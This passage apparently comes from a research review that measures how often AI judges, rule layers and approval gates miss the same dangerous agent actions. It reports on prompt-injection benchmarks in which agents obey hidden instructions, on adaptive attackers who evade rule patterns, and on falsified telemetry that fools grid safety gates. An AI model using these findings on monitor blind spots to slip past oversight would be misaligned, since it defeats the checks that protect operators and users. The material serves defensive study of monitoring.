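Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and always answer with certainty. They would agree by chance on about 65% of questions (0.64 where both are right, plus 0.04/3 where both choose the same wrong answer). If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means they agree no more often than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. With two options, definite answers and equal accuracy, CAPA is the same as phi.

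Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The judges had to mark each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Some of this is justified, because a model that resembles a good judge is likely to be good itself. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' true accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

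Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they used each judge's own answers as the answer key, which meant that a judge accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones, whose correct answers they sometimes marked wrong.

So for a consensus gate, the agent's similarity to its judges matters as well as the judges' similarity to each other. Three judges with little in common could still each share a blind spot with the agent.

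### More accurate models share more of their mistakes

On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both answer a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer adds only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds five points, a shared developer adds seven, and a shared base architecture adds eight.

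Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, on both MMLU-Pro and a second set of reasoning tasks.

The trend may mean that developers are converging on the same blind spots, or it may come partly from mistakes in the answer keys. As models improve, questions with wrong keys could make up a growing share of their remaining "errors". Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong and two strong models both give the true answer to those questions. If they also both fail on another 2%, and choose the same wrong option on half of those, they will seem to agree on 75% of their shared errors. For two weaker models that both fail on another 18% instead, the figure is only 55%. Repeating the comparison on a test with carefully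 checked answers would show how much of the trend comes from wrong keys.

The trend also rests on models from early 2025 or before, and the newest evidence does not show whether it continues in later ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) grouped 15 more recent models by how often they gave the same answers, and the groups followed ability more than company. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the paper used raw agreement, which includes shared correct answers, so the strong models would have formed a group even if their errors had been unrelated.

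### What nine judges add to one

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured phi directly for a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items in each of four tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three tasks, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. In the fourth task, RewardBench, the model chooses the better of two chatbot replies.

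| Task | Average phi | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, five judges were worth 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding the other four raised that by only 0.22. The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because Kohli could identify that judge only by checking the answers. Still, a panel that costs nine times as much should do more than match that judge.

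Phi stayed close to 0.39 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the sampling more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised phi to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

These results are for majority voting. The same data look better for a gate that requires all nine judges to approve an action. All nine were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, so if every item were an unsafe action and every wrong label an approval, the gate would let 5.1% through, compared with 28.2% for the best judge alone. Assuming independent errors gives an estimate of about 0.004%, and the common-cause model with the measured phi gives about 12.7%, so neither calculation could replace counting the shared errors. But all nine judges were right on only 290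 items, so if the items were safe actions and the wrong labels objections, the gate would stop 71% of them.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique and colleagues tested their 15 models, without Internet access, on 305 four-option questions about Colombian law. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the correct answer. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, even with the weaker models included.

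On average, 87% of the wrong answers to a question were for the same option. This isn't directly comparable with the 60% on HELM, which is an average over pairs of models. If eight models fail on a question and seven of them choose the same option, that option has 87.5% of the wrong answers, but only 21 of the 28 pairs, or 75%, agree. The level expected by chance is also different. When only two models fail and both guess, the more popular wrong option gets two thirds of their answers on average, and when only one fails, the share is always 100%. Even so, 87% is high enough to suggest that many models tend to choose the same wrong answers.

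### Why do they share mistakes?

Shared lineage is the easiest explanation to test, but it only partly explains why models make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the two pairs from the same company had a phi of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company cut the panel to seven judges and its effective votes to 1.93. Kohli attributes the drop to the best judges failing on the same hard items. However, the two excluded judges, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o-mini, were among those that had contributed most to the panel's diversity, so their removal may be enough to explain the drop.

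Models sold by different companies may also share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They know of no publicly stated connection between the models. A buyer who chose both for diversity would get almost no diversity if an undisclosed connection exists.

None of these studies varied the models' training data, so they can't test whether shared data causes shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues have some indirect evidence. The trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models that developers had further trained to follow instructions, and switching to a different architecture, Mamba, didn't seem to be enough to restore diversity. Both findings are consistent with the cause being the data or the later training, but they are far from proof. Goel and colleagues point out that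 to establish a cause, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

*Hard questions* produce shared errors even among unrelated judges, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs. To see how much of the correlation this explains, Kohli divided the MNLI items into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This kept the link between errors and difficulty but removed any other connection between the judges. Phi fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so human disagreement explains little of the correlation. But difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense is the share of models that would fail on an item. Kohli's test therefore leaves shared errors unexplained when people find an item easy but nearly all models find it hard, and these are the items on which a panel of models fails.

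*Attractive wrong options* would explain why models that fail tend to choose the same answer. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the accompanying passages. On three of them, it gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Bradley then removed the questions too and asked the model to choose from the list of answers. It still strongly favoured some answers, including, in at least one case, the same wrong one. The wording of an option alone can therefore make a model more likely to choose it. On the Colombian test, models often missed questions whose correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", and chose a more concrete option instead.

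None of these results distinguish between models choosing a wrong answer because it is attractive and choosing it because they learned the same misconception from shared data. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong answers are nearly right, so two good models could choose the same one for a good reason. Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate this effect, because test writers make the wrong options tempting. An agent's proposed action doesn't come with tempting alternatives, though the explanation given for it may be tempting.

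Faulty answer keys matter most on the questions where models agree most. All 37 of Bradley's models got the same 160 questions wrong, and on seven of these at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Among the ten hardest Colombian questions, one had contradictory figures in an answer option, two depended on a document that the models hadn't received, and one concerned a court ruling too recent for their training data. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that every model on Kohli's panel got wrong, no label was chosen by at least half of the human labellers.

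In some of the most dramatic cases of apparent shared error, therefore, the models were right or had no fair chance of answering correctly. These cases can't account for the thousands of errors that a typical pair of models shared in Bradley's data. An automatic count of shared errors includes them all, and a person has to check the questions by hand to find them.

### Agreement still carries information

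Correlated errors make agreement between models less informative, but not worthless. When Kohli's nine judges all gave the same label on MNLI, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority label when at least one judge differed. If the judges had erred independently, unanimous labels would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time instead of 9.1%. Agreement is therefore not proof that a label is right, but users who check the cases with disagreement first will find many more errors than if they choose cases at random.

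Majority voting can also be useful when nobody knows in advance which model is best. The 15-model vote on Colombian law scored lower than the top four models but higher than the other eleven, and about ten points higher than the average model.

A system that learns when to trust agreement between models may do better than simple voting. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a small neural network to choose among the answers of three open models. The network used the answers' similarity in meaning, how sound the reasoning looked, each model's stated confidence and its past accuracy on similar questions. On 800 test questions in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, the network averaged 60.3% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. When the options included a plausible falsehood, the network chose it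 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the majority vote.

This seems to contradict Kohli, who concluded that no weighting scheme could get around the correlation. But the methods Kohli tested used only the votes, while Kallem's combiner also used the text of the answers and the reasoning behind them. The similarity of the answers was its most valuable input. Removing it lowered the accuracy of a simpler version from 59.1% to 54.0%.

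Kallem's result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. The three models were small (seven or eight billion parameters each), and the combiner learned from only about 3,200 questions with known answers. Kallem warns that it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks, where agreement may mean something different. In one case study, most of the models reportedly repeat a myth about vaccines while two others answer cautiously, which is impossible with only three models. A combiner that chooses among the models' answers also can't give a correct answer when all of them are wrong.

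### Average accuracy and the rare dangerous action

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 proposed actions are unsafe, and a gate approves every safe action and half of the unsafe ones. It is right 99.5% of the time, and its approval lowers the chance that an action is unsafe from 1% to about 0.5%, but it still lets 50 unsafe actions run. A gate that blocks all the unsafe actions and 50 safe ones has the same accuracy.

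An average phi can also hide a stronger correlation between judges' errors on a rare class. In Kohli's MNLI test, "contradiction" was the rarest correct label, with 165 of the 1,000 items. Phi was 0.48 on those items, compared with 0.39 overall. If the same were true of unsafe actions, a phi measured on ordinary traffic would understate how correlated the judges' errors are on those actions.

All nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong on 51 MNLI items. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of these and split between two wrong labels on the other 22, which a check for disagreement would have flagged. If judges can only approve or block, they always agree when they are all wrong, so the check would miss those errors.

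Collecting more results of the same kind would fill this gap slowly. If 1% of actions are unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten unsafe ones, too few to estimate how often a whole panel misses one. A useful test therefore has to consist largely of unsafe actions.

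## Do models that review agent actions miss the same dangerous ones?

Yang's test contains 1,119 agent actions. Of these, 560 are dangerous commands and code that a gate should block because they leak data, expose passwords, destroy files or give an intruder lasting access. That is enough dangerous actions to count directly the ones that more than one model misses. Another 379 actions are safe. The other 180 call only for a warning, and Yang left them out of both error rates.

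Five reviewers judged all the actions. One was the rule layer of 174 patterns from AgentTrust, a gate that Yang also develops. The other four were general-purpose language models: GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Each model read the action and its parameters, rated it for five kinds of risk and answered allow, warn, block or review, where "review" means escalating to a human. Yang hid each action's written description from the models because it often revealed the answer. When another model, from DeepSeek, saw the descriptions for one set of 189 actions, its misses on that set fell from seven to none.

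All the gates that Yang analysed require unanimous approval. Yang counts the escalation of a dangerous action as a catch in the *lenient count* and as a miss in the *strict count*.

### Two judges, or one judge and the rules

On the lenient count, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%). If their errors were independent, they would share about six misses (1.1%), but they shared 29 (5.2%). The rule layer, a set of patterns, missed 75 on its own, more than either model. But it shared only seven misses with Opus (1.3%), close to the eight expected from independent errors (1.4%). Replacing Haiku with the rules therefore cut the gate's misses from 29 to seven.

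The other pairs followed the same pattern. On the strict count, the median phi between two judges was 0.43, and all six pairs were significantly correlated. Between the rules and a judge, the median phi was 0.01, and none of the four pairs was significantly correlated. Judges seem to share errors about dangerous commands roughly as much as Kohli's panel did on language tasks, where it averaged 0.33 to 0.44.

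### How many layers is a pair worth?

Yang expresses these results as *multiplication-equivalent layers*, the number of independent reviewers that would let through the same share of dangerous actions:

layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

*g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two reviewers is the square root of their product. Haiku and Opus both miss 10.5%, so *g* is 10.5%, and the pair counts as ln(0.0518)/ln(0.1054) = 1.32 layers. The second judge adds about a third as much as an independent one would. For the rules and Opus, *g* is 11.9% and the result is 2.06, which is above 2 because they share slightly fewer misses than they would by chance.

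Unlike effective votes, this number can be used in the multiplication argument because it is calculated from the joint miss rate. Raising 10.5% to the power of 1.32 gives that rate, 5.2%.

The formula can count a pair as more than one layer even when their errors overlap completely. Suppose a rule layer misses 50% of dangerous actions and a judge misses 5%, all of which the rules miss too. The rules add nothing, and the joint miss rate is 5%. But *g* is 15.8%, so the formula gives 1.62 layers. Yang calls this lowest possible value the *floor* and reports it next to each result. The more the two miss rates differ, the higher the floor.

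The table uses the strict count. The expected numbers come from multiplying the individual miss rates.

| Gate | Dangerous actions missed, of 560 | Expected if errors were independent | Layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 12 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 8 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 6 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 10.5 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
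| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 11 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 8 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14 | 15 | 2.03 | 1.09 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 8.5 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| All four judges | 19 | 0.2 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 0.02 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Any two judges together count as 1.22 to 1.44 layers, while the rules combined with any one judge count as 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges miss the same 19 actions, about 120 times as many as they would if their misses were independent, and more than the rules and any single judge both miss. On the lenient count, though, all four judges miss only five actions, fewer than the rules combined with any of three of the four judges. So a developer who has people to handle escalations could reasonably prefer the four judges.

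Adding the rules to all four judges leaves two misses out of 560. That is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 1.3%.

### Judges from three companies

On the lenient count, pairing GPT-5.5 with a Claude model seems to help. Those pairs are worth 1.40 to 1.57 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for two Claude models. On the strict count, the gap roughly halves. GPT-5.5's verdicts also came from an older run with no record of the date, settings or exact model version, so differences in procedure may explain some of the remaining gap.

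DeepSeek's model provides a cleaner test. Yang gave it 819 of the actions, one at a time, and logged which version answered. On the 431 dangerous actions, pairing it with each of the other judges was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models. The pair with GPT-5.5 was worth only 1.26, even though the two models come from different companies and were run separately. Pairing DeepSeek's model with the rules was worth 1.83.

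So on these actions, much as with Kohli's panel, a developer gained little or nothing from buying the second judge elsewhere.

Reviewers that miss different dangerous actions may still raise the same false alarms. On 246 safe actions, DeepSeek's model and the rules each raised 17 false alarms and shared six of them, while chance would produce about one shared alarm. These were harmless commands that look like probing or data theft. Yang doesn't base further claims on so few cases. If one objection is enough to block an action, the overlap helps, because the pair blocks 28 safe actions instead of the 33 or so expected by chance.

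### What one more reviewer adds

Developers usually choose a reviewer by its accuracy when tested alone. To see whether that accuracy predicts a reviewer's value in a gate, Yang left out each of the four judges in turn and looked at the dangerous actions that the other three all missed. On the strict count, the rule layer caught between 17 and 28 of these actions per panel, for a total of 86. The omitted judges caught a total of 22, with one judge catching none and the best catching 13. Both totals count an action once for each panel that missed it.

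Yang then added a pack of patterns for cloud services to the rule layer. This lowered the layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the number of extra catches stayed at 86. Almost all of the pack's new catches were in one set of actions, and the judges had already caught all of those. A much weaker rule engine with 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own, still added nine extra catches in total.

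The cloud pack also shows a weakness in the new measure. On the set where the pack made a difference, the combined score for the rules and Opus fell from 2.05 layers to 1.88, although together they missed one action both before and after. The pack had helped the rules catch more of the actions that Opus already caught, so a larger share of the rules' remaining misses were ones that Opus also missed. A fall in layers doesn't necessarily mean that a gate has become less safe, so anyone comparing gates still needs the joint miss rates.

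Yang's result shows that a developer can't work out from a reviewer's accuracy alone what the reviewer will add. The result covers only one pack and fewer than twenty new catches, so it doesn't show that a new rule is always redundant.

### How far the contrast holds

The rule layer had an advantage on most of these actions. Its developers had tuned it on the first set (129 dangerous actions) and patched it after seeing what it missed in the second (344). Undoing the patches changed the second set's results only slightly. The third set (87) covers cloud accounts, databases, software supply chains and other areas that the default rules weren't designed for. The rule layer missed 46 of those 87 actions, or 52.9%, compared with about 6% on each of the other sets. These were also relatively clear cases, because the project had discarded every action on which a human checker disagreed with the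 original label.

A rule layer that misses 53% of dangerous actions will let through about half of what its partner misses, even if its errors are independent. On the second set, replacing a judge with the rules significantly reduced misses in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the strict count. On the unfamiliar set, the rules did better in only one of the 12. Yang therefore withdrew the general claim that a judge with rules beats two judges.

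The difference in layers is clearest when the three sets are combined. Within each set, the pairs that combine the rules with a judge are still higher, but the confidence intervals overlap. On the first set, no dangerous action got past both the rules and a judge, so Yang could calculate only a lower limit for those pairs.

Yang also tried to show that the rules and the judges miss actions independently, which takes more than failing to find a correlation. The test used an odds ratio, which is the odds that one reviewer misses an action when the other missed it, divided by the odds when the other caught it. A ratio of 1 means independence. Yang decided in advance to count a pair as independent if its 90% interval lay entirely between 0.5 and 2. On the lenient count, all four pairs failed. The interval for the rules and GPT-5.5 was wide, from 0.31 to 10.02, because they shared only two misses.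 The interval for the rules and Sonnet ran from 0.36 to 1.35.

A ratio below 1 would help a gate, since it means that two reviewers tend to miss different actions, but the upper end of the ratio's range matters more for safety. For the rules and Opus, the upper end is 1.79, which corresponds to a joint miss rate of about 2.2% at their measured miss rates. That is worse than the 1.4% expected from independence but much better than the 5.2% for Haiku and Opus. The data therefore support using the rules as a second reviewer for Opus on these actions, even though they don't establish that the two reviewers' misses are independent.

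All four pairs met a second criterion, that phi be below 0.30. Yang had planned to run the judge pairs through the same test as a check. One of the correlated judge pairs, with an odds ratio of 8.5, also passed, and this result disqualified the criterion.

The contrast was weaker on the shell commands in RedCode-Exec, a collection from another team. The rules missed 431 of the 558 risky snippets, and the three Claude judges missed between 336 and 407. Yang rescaled the number of layers so that 0 is the floor and 1 is independence. On these snippets, pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own actions. The errors of the rules and a judge still overlapped less than those of two judges, but they were only about halfway to independence. The rules weren't necessarily the better second reviewer, because they missed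 more of these snippets than any of the judges did.

None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the gate. Someone who knows the patterns can write a harmful command that avoids all of them, and then only has to fool the judge. Yang found one earlier measurement of this kind, by Alotaibi and colleagues, which used an adaptive attacker against a stack of seven defences for a chat model. Failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs of defences that could be measured, with phi between 0.30 and 0.75. All seven defences depended on the same underlying model, so the result may not apply to hand-written rules, but it gives no reason to expect failures to stay independent under attack.

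### Are some actions simply harder?

Eckhardt and Lee showed that reviewers can miss the same cases just because some cases are harder than others. Yang tried to measure how much of the overlap in reviewers' misses this explains by scoring each action's difficulty as the share of *other* reviewers that missed it. If difficulty explained all of the overlap, two reviewers' misses should be unrelated among actions of equal difficulty.

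The share of excess joint misses explained by difficulty depended on whose misses were used to score difficulty. Using the other two judges, difficulty explained 61.8% of the excess on the strict count and 53.9% on the lenient one. Adding the rule layer reduced these figures to 48.1% and 31.8%. The rules' misses are a weak indication of what a language model finds hard, so including them makes the score less accurate. But two judges also give an imperfect measure of difficulty, and Yang concludes that the data can't determine the share.

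The overlap in misses that remains after allowing for difficulty is not evidence that the judges share a flaw. Yang tested for one possible shared flaw, trouble catching disguised commands such as encoded text, but these got past two judges at once less often than plain commands of similar difficulty. That comparison rests on very few joint misses, so it can rule out only a strong effect.

The best remedy for a developer depends on why the judges miss the same actions. If the judges share a flaw, a differently trained judge could help. If the actions are hard for any language model to judge from their text, a different kind of check or more information would help more.

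### When "ask a human" counts as a catch

The GPT-5.5 judge escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, the rules escalated three, and the Claude judges escalated between two and 17 each. According to Yang, five conclusions reversed depending on how these escalations were counted.

| Result | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
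| Its phi with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which replacing a judge with the rules significantly reduced misses | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra catches from adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Layers for pairs that include GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

"Reversed" is too strong for some of these results. GPT-5.5 goes from by far the most accurate judge to an ordinary one, but its advantage in layers only shrinks. In every row, though, the lenient count makes the judge that escalates most look better.

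Neither way of counting escalations is right for every gate, because an escalation's value depends on the person who receives it, and Yang's tests included no such person. Unless a published miss rate comes with an explanation of how escalations were counted, readers can't tell whether the judge is very good or escalates very often.

### Which model gave the verdict?

Yang asked for Claude Opus 5 to judge the actions in 112 batches, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. Twelve of these substitutions followed a refusal and two left some other trace. The other 36 were visible only in a log field that records which model gave each answer. Yang had expected substitutions to be rare and planned to analyse only the version that answered most batches. That would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so Yang instead reported results for both versions together and for each separately.

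The substitutions were uneven, with the older model judging 79% of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar set and 32% in the set used to tune the rules. Without the log, a difference between the two models could have been mistaken for a difference between familiar and unfamiliar actions. The main result still holds because neither model's misses were noticeably correlated with the rules' misses.

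Yang reran the three Claude judges with fixed versions, replacing the newer models with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, while Sonnet 5 had missed 95. But Sonnet 4.6 also raised 76 false alarms on the 379 safe actions, compared with four for Sonnet 5, so the main difference was that it objected more readily. In an earlier run under different conditions, a model recorded as the same Sonnet 4.6 had raised only six false alarms.

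The number of layers barely changed through these changes in version. With the versions fixed, pairs of judges counted as 1.20 to 1.37 layers on the strict count, and the rules paired with a judge counted as 1.88 to 2.18. The overlap between two reviewers' errors may therefore carry over to a new version better than their individual miss rates do. A developer still has to remeasure a gate when a model or the way of prompting it changes, because what gets through depends on both.

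### A gate made only of rules

Goel and colleagues found that judges tend to favour models that resemble them, so a judge's errors may depend on which model runs the agent. A fixed rule does not have this bias. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested one rule-based gate with two unrelated agent models, Gemma 4 26B and Llama 3.3 70B.

In *NOMOS*, a language model reads a company's written policy in advance and proposes rules, and ordinary code then repairs or discards those that could never work. For example, one proposed rule blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated, including the tools that do the authenticating. The finished gate calls no model and bases its decisions on the proposed action, tool results and the user's own messages. It ignores any claim by the agent that the user has approved something.

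On a benchmark of airline customer service, 66.3% of the Gemma agent's changes to records broke the policy. With the gate, 2.6% did. The same ten rules reduced the Llama agent's share from 86.9% to 7.1%. That 7.1% is two violations among 28 changes in 250 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 23%. The gate refused another 250 attempted changes.

The Llama agent nevertheless succeeded in 46.8% of its 250 runs with the gate, compared with 22.8% without it. That is 117 successful runs, but the agent made only 28 changes, so at least 89 of those runs changed nothing. Much of the gain must therefore come from tasks where the right outcome is to leave the booking alone. A business whose customers mostly ask for permitted changes might see less benefit.

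Yu and colleagues also tested the gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which documents contain hidden instructions from an attacker. In its banking tasks, attacks succeeded against the two undefended agents in 46.5% and 44.1% of trials. With the gate, no attacks succeeded. The agents still attempted the attacker's action in about 40% of trials, so the gate stopped them. However, the rules allow payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. In 8 of 288 trials with Gemma and 11 of 140 with Llama, the agent responded to the hidden instructions by paying someone in that history.

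The loss of useful work varied widely between tasks. In a simulated Slack workspace with no attack, the Gemma agent's success rate fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rules allow messages and links only to targets the user has named, but ordinary office requests often depend on people and pages the agent finds by reading. On travel bookings, the loss was only five percentage points.

These are the developers' own tests of a proprietary system whose code they haven't released. They also wrote the AgentDojo policies, partly with knowledge of the benchmark's attacks, although the airline policy came with its benchmark. The gate made some clear mistakes, such as refusing cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allows. If the compiler misses a sentence of the policy, nothing enforces that sentence.

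*NOMOS* supports the narrower claim that one set of rules can restrain two different agents. It doesn't measure how often rules and judges miss the same action. Its closest evidence is an audit in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 160 changes that a separate, hand-written rule checker had already classified. When the judge saw only the clauses that the checker covers, the two disagreed on 77 changes. The transcripts showed that the judge had the facts wrong in 30 of these cases and that the checker had missed a violation in three. Most of the others were about how to interpret the policy, such as whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes. Because the audit examined disagreements, it can't reveal violations that both the judge and the checker missed.

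### Joint failures in payment approval

Few other researchers have counted how often reviewers misjudge the same agent action. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) did so for payments to fictional suppliers. The main test used twelve reviewers, pairing each of four small open-weight models with each of three records to check the payment against: the invoice e-mail, the company's supplier file or the supplier's own website. The tests included attempts to get fraudulent payments approved and legitimate ones blocked.

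Under attack, reviewers that shared a model were no more likely to fail together than those that didn't. Joint failure had a correlation of 0.01 with sharing a model and 0.70 with sharing a record. The errors that two reviewers shared without an attack didn't predict their joint failures under attack either, with a correlation of −0.11. This is a reason for caution about Yang's figures, which all come from actions that nobody had adapted to the gate. But the evidence is weak, because Zanolini's reviewers made few errors without an attack, which left little to correlate.

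A deterministic check helped, as it did in Yang's tests. Because of one attack, no way of combining the twelve models' votes could both stop every fraud and approve every legitimate payment across the attacks in the study. Adding a rule engine that checks the payment against the supplier file made such a combination possible. Zanolini had planned to compare results with and without the rule engine before collecting the data, but the comparison covers only those attacks.

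The finding that a shared model hardly matters is compatible with the strong correlations between Yang's judges. Those judges all read the same text and had no outside record to check it against, so in Zanolini's terms they shared a single source, whichever company supplied the model.

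## What happens when every reviewer relies on the same false information?

Zanolini's payment reviewers tended to fail together when they checked a payment against the same record, whichever models they ran on. This can happen even when every reviewer reasons well. Suppose three neighbours tell you that the last bus leaves at 11:40 because they all read the timetable at the stop correctly, but the bus company changed the times last week and nobody replaced the poster. You would have to phone the company to get the right time, because a fourth neighbour would be relying on the same poster.

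Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a similar example in which three analysts predict that a firm will default. If one has read the firm's accounts, another has seen its bank payments and the third has interviewed its suppliers, their agreement is strong evidence. If all three relied on the same credit-rating report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that report. The predictions can look identical in both cases, and Bara proves that no method using only the predictions can always distinguish the two cases.

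Bara also had a language model write reports on synthetic documents and combined the reports as if they were independent. With one report, the range of estimates contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same underlying evidence, it did so only 26% of the time, because each extra report made the combined estimate more confident without adding much information. Filtering out similar reports is a poor remedy, since the filter Bara tested responded strongly to changes in wording and hardly at all to a fourfold change in the number of real sources.

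Tests that supply true records can't reveal this problem. Suppose a shared record makes 5% of unsafe actions look safe, and the reviewers reason perfectly. Each reviewer misses those same 5%, so the phi correlation between their misses is 1 and the joint miss rate is 5% for any number of reviewers. The same reviewers would miss nothing on a test set with true records.

### A formal definition

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, defines the failure for gates that check actions on an electricity grid. Each piece of evidence has a *provenance*, meaning the measurement channels and stored records it depends on. Let *E* be the evidence that the gate reads, κ a corruption of some of those channels or records, and *E*κ the evidence after the corruption. The gate's decision *G* on a request is 1 if it approves and 0 if it rejects. Then κ causes a *shared-evidence failure* for a request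 if

*G*(request, *E*κ) = 1, but carrying out the request would break the safety limits.

The agent and the gate draw on the same channels and records, so when these are corrupted, the same false information leads the agent to propose an action and the gate to approve it. Xia argues that a gate has to handle both attacks and accidents because the evidence doesn't show which one caused the corruption.

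Read literally, the definition also includes unsafe requests that the gate would have approved even if the evidence were true. Measuring the harm done by the corruption therefore also requires knowing the gate's error rate when nothing is corrupted.

### A gate that shares the agent's picture of the grid

The setting is a feeder, the part of the grid that carries power from a substation to customers. Solar panels on a feeder push its voltage up, so the operator caps how much power they may export. An agent can ask to raise the caps, and the request is safe if the voltage everywhere on the feeder stays within 5% of its nominal value.

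An ordinary gate first tests the action on a *twin*, a computer model of the grid. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested such a gate on a small transmission network, with a random program standing in for a manipulated agent. The program made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials, and the gate released none of them. But Rafy used the gate's own model and records to decide which proposals were unsafe, so the result shows only that the gate follows its own rule, as Rafy acknowledges. When the lines' true capacities were 20% below the recorded ones, the gate accepted 30% of unsafe actions. With errors of up to 20% in the measured loads, it accepted 5.6% of them.

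Xia modeled the true grid as a standard 123-point test feeder with 26 solar installations added. The gates had no access to this model. The operator's twin was a separate model that relied on stored records, sensors, load forecasts and telemetry from the solar units. A hidden evaluator scored every decision against the true grid. All 1,654 requests would bring the highest voltage to between about 1% below the upper limit and 1.5% above it.

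Given true evidence, the ordinary gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. Xia then simulated an attacker who falsified the solar telemetry but kept it consistent with the other readings. The gate approved 95% of the 147 unsafe requests in this part of the test, although it would have rejected 99% of them given true telemetry.

The gate's tests for bad data check whether readings conflict with one another. The solar telemetry is almost the only evidence about conditions at the solar units, so there is little to contradict it, and the twin's estimate of the grid follows it. The attack typically raised the main test statistic by 0.9, far less than the rise of about 30 needed to set off an alarm.

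### Why margins and repeated questions did little

Xia compared the ordinary gate with several alternatives, some of which read four smart meters at customers' premises through a channel the attacker couldn't alter.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, falsified telemetry | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase labels | Safe requests rejected, true evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 42% | 3% |
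| With a 0.5% margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| With a 1% margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Solar telemetry read again, compared with the estimate | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Solar telemetry read again, used as a direct check | 82% | 29% | 18% |
| Smart meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
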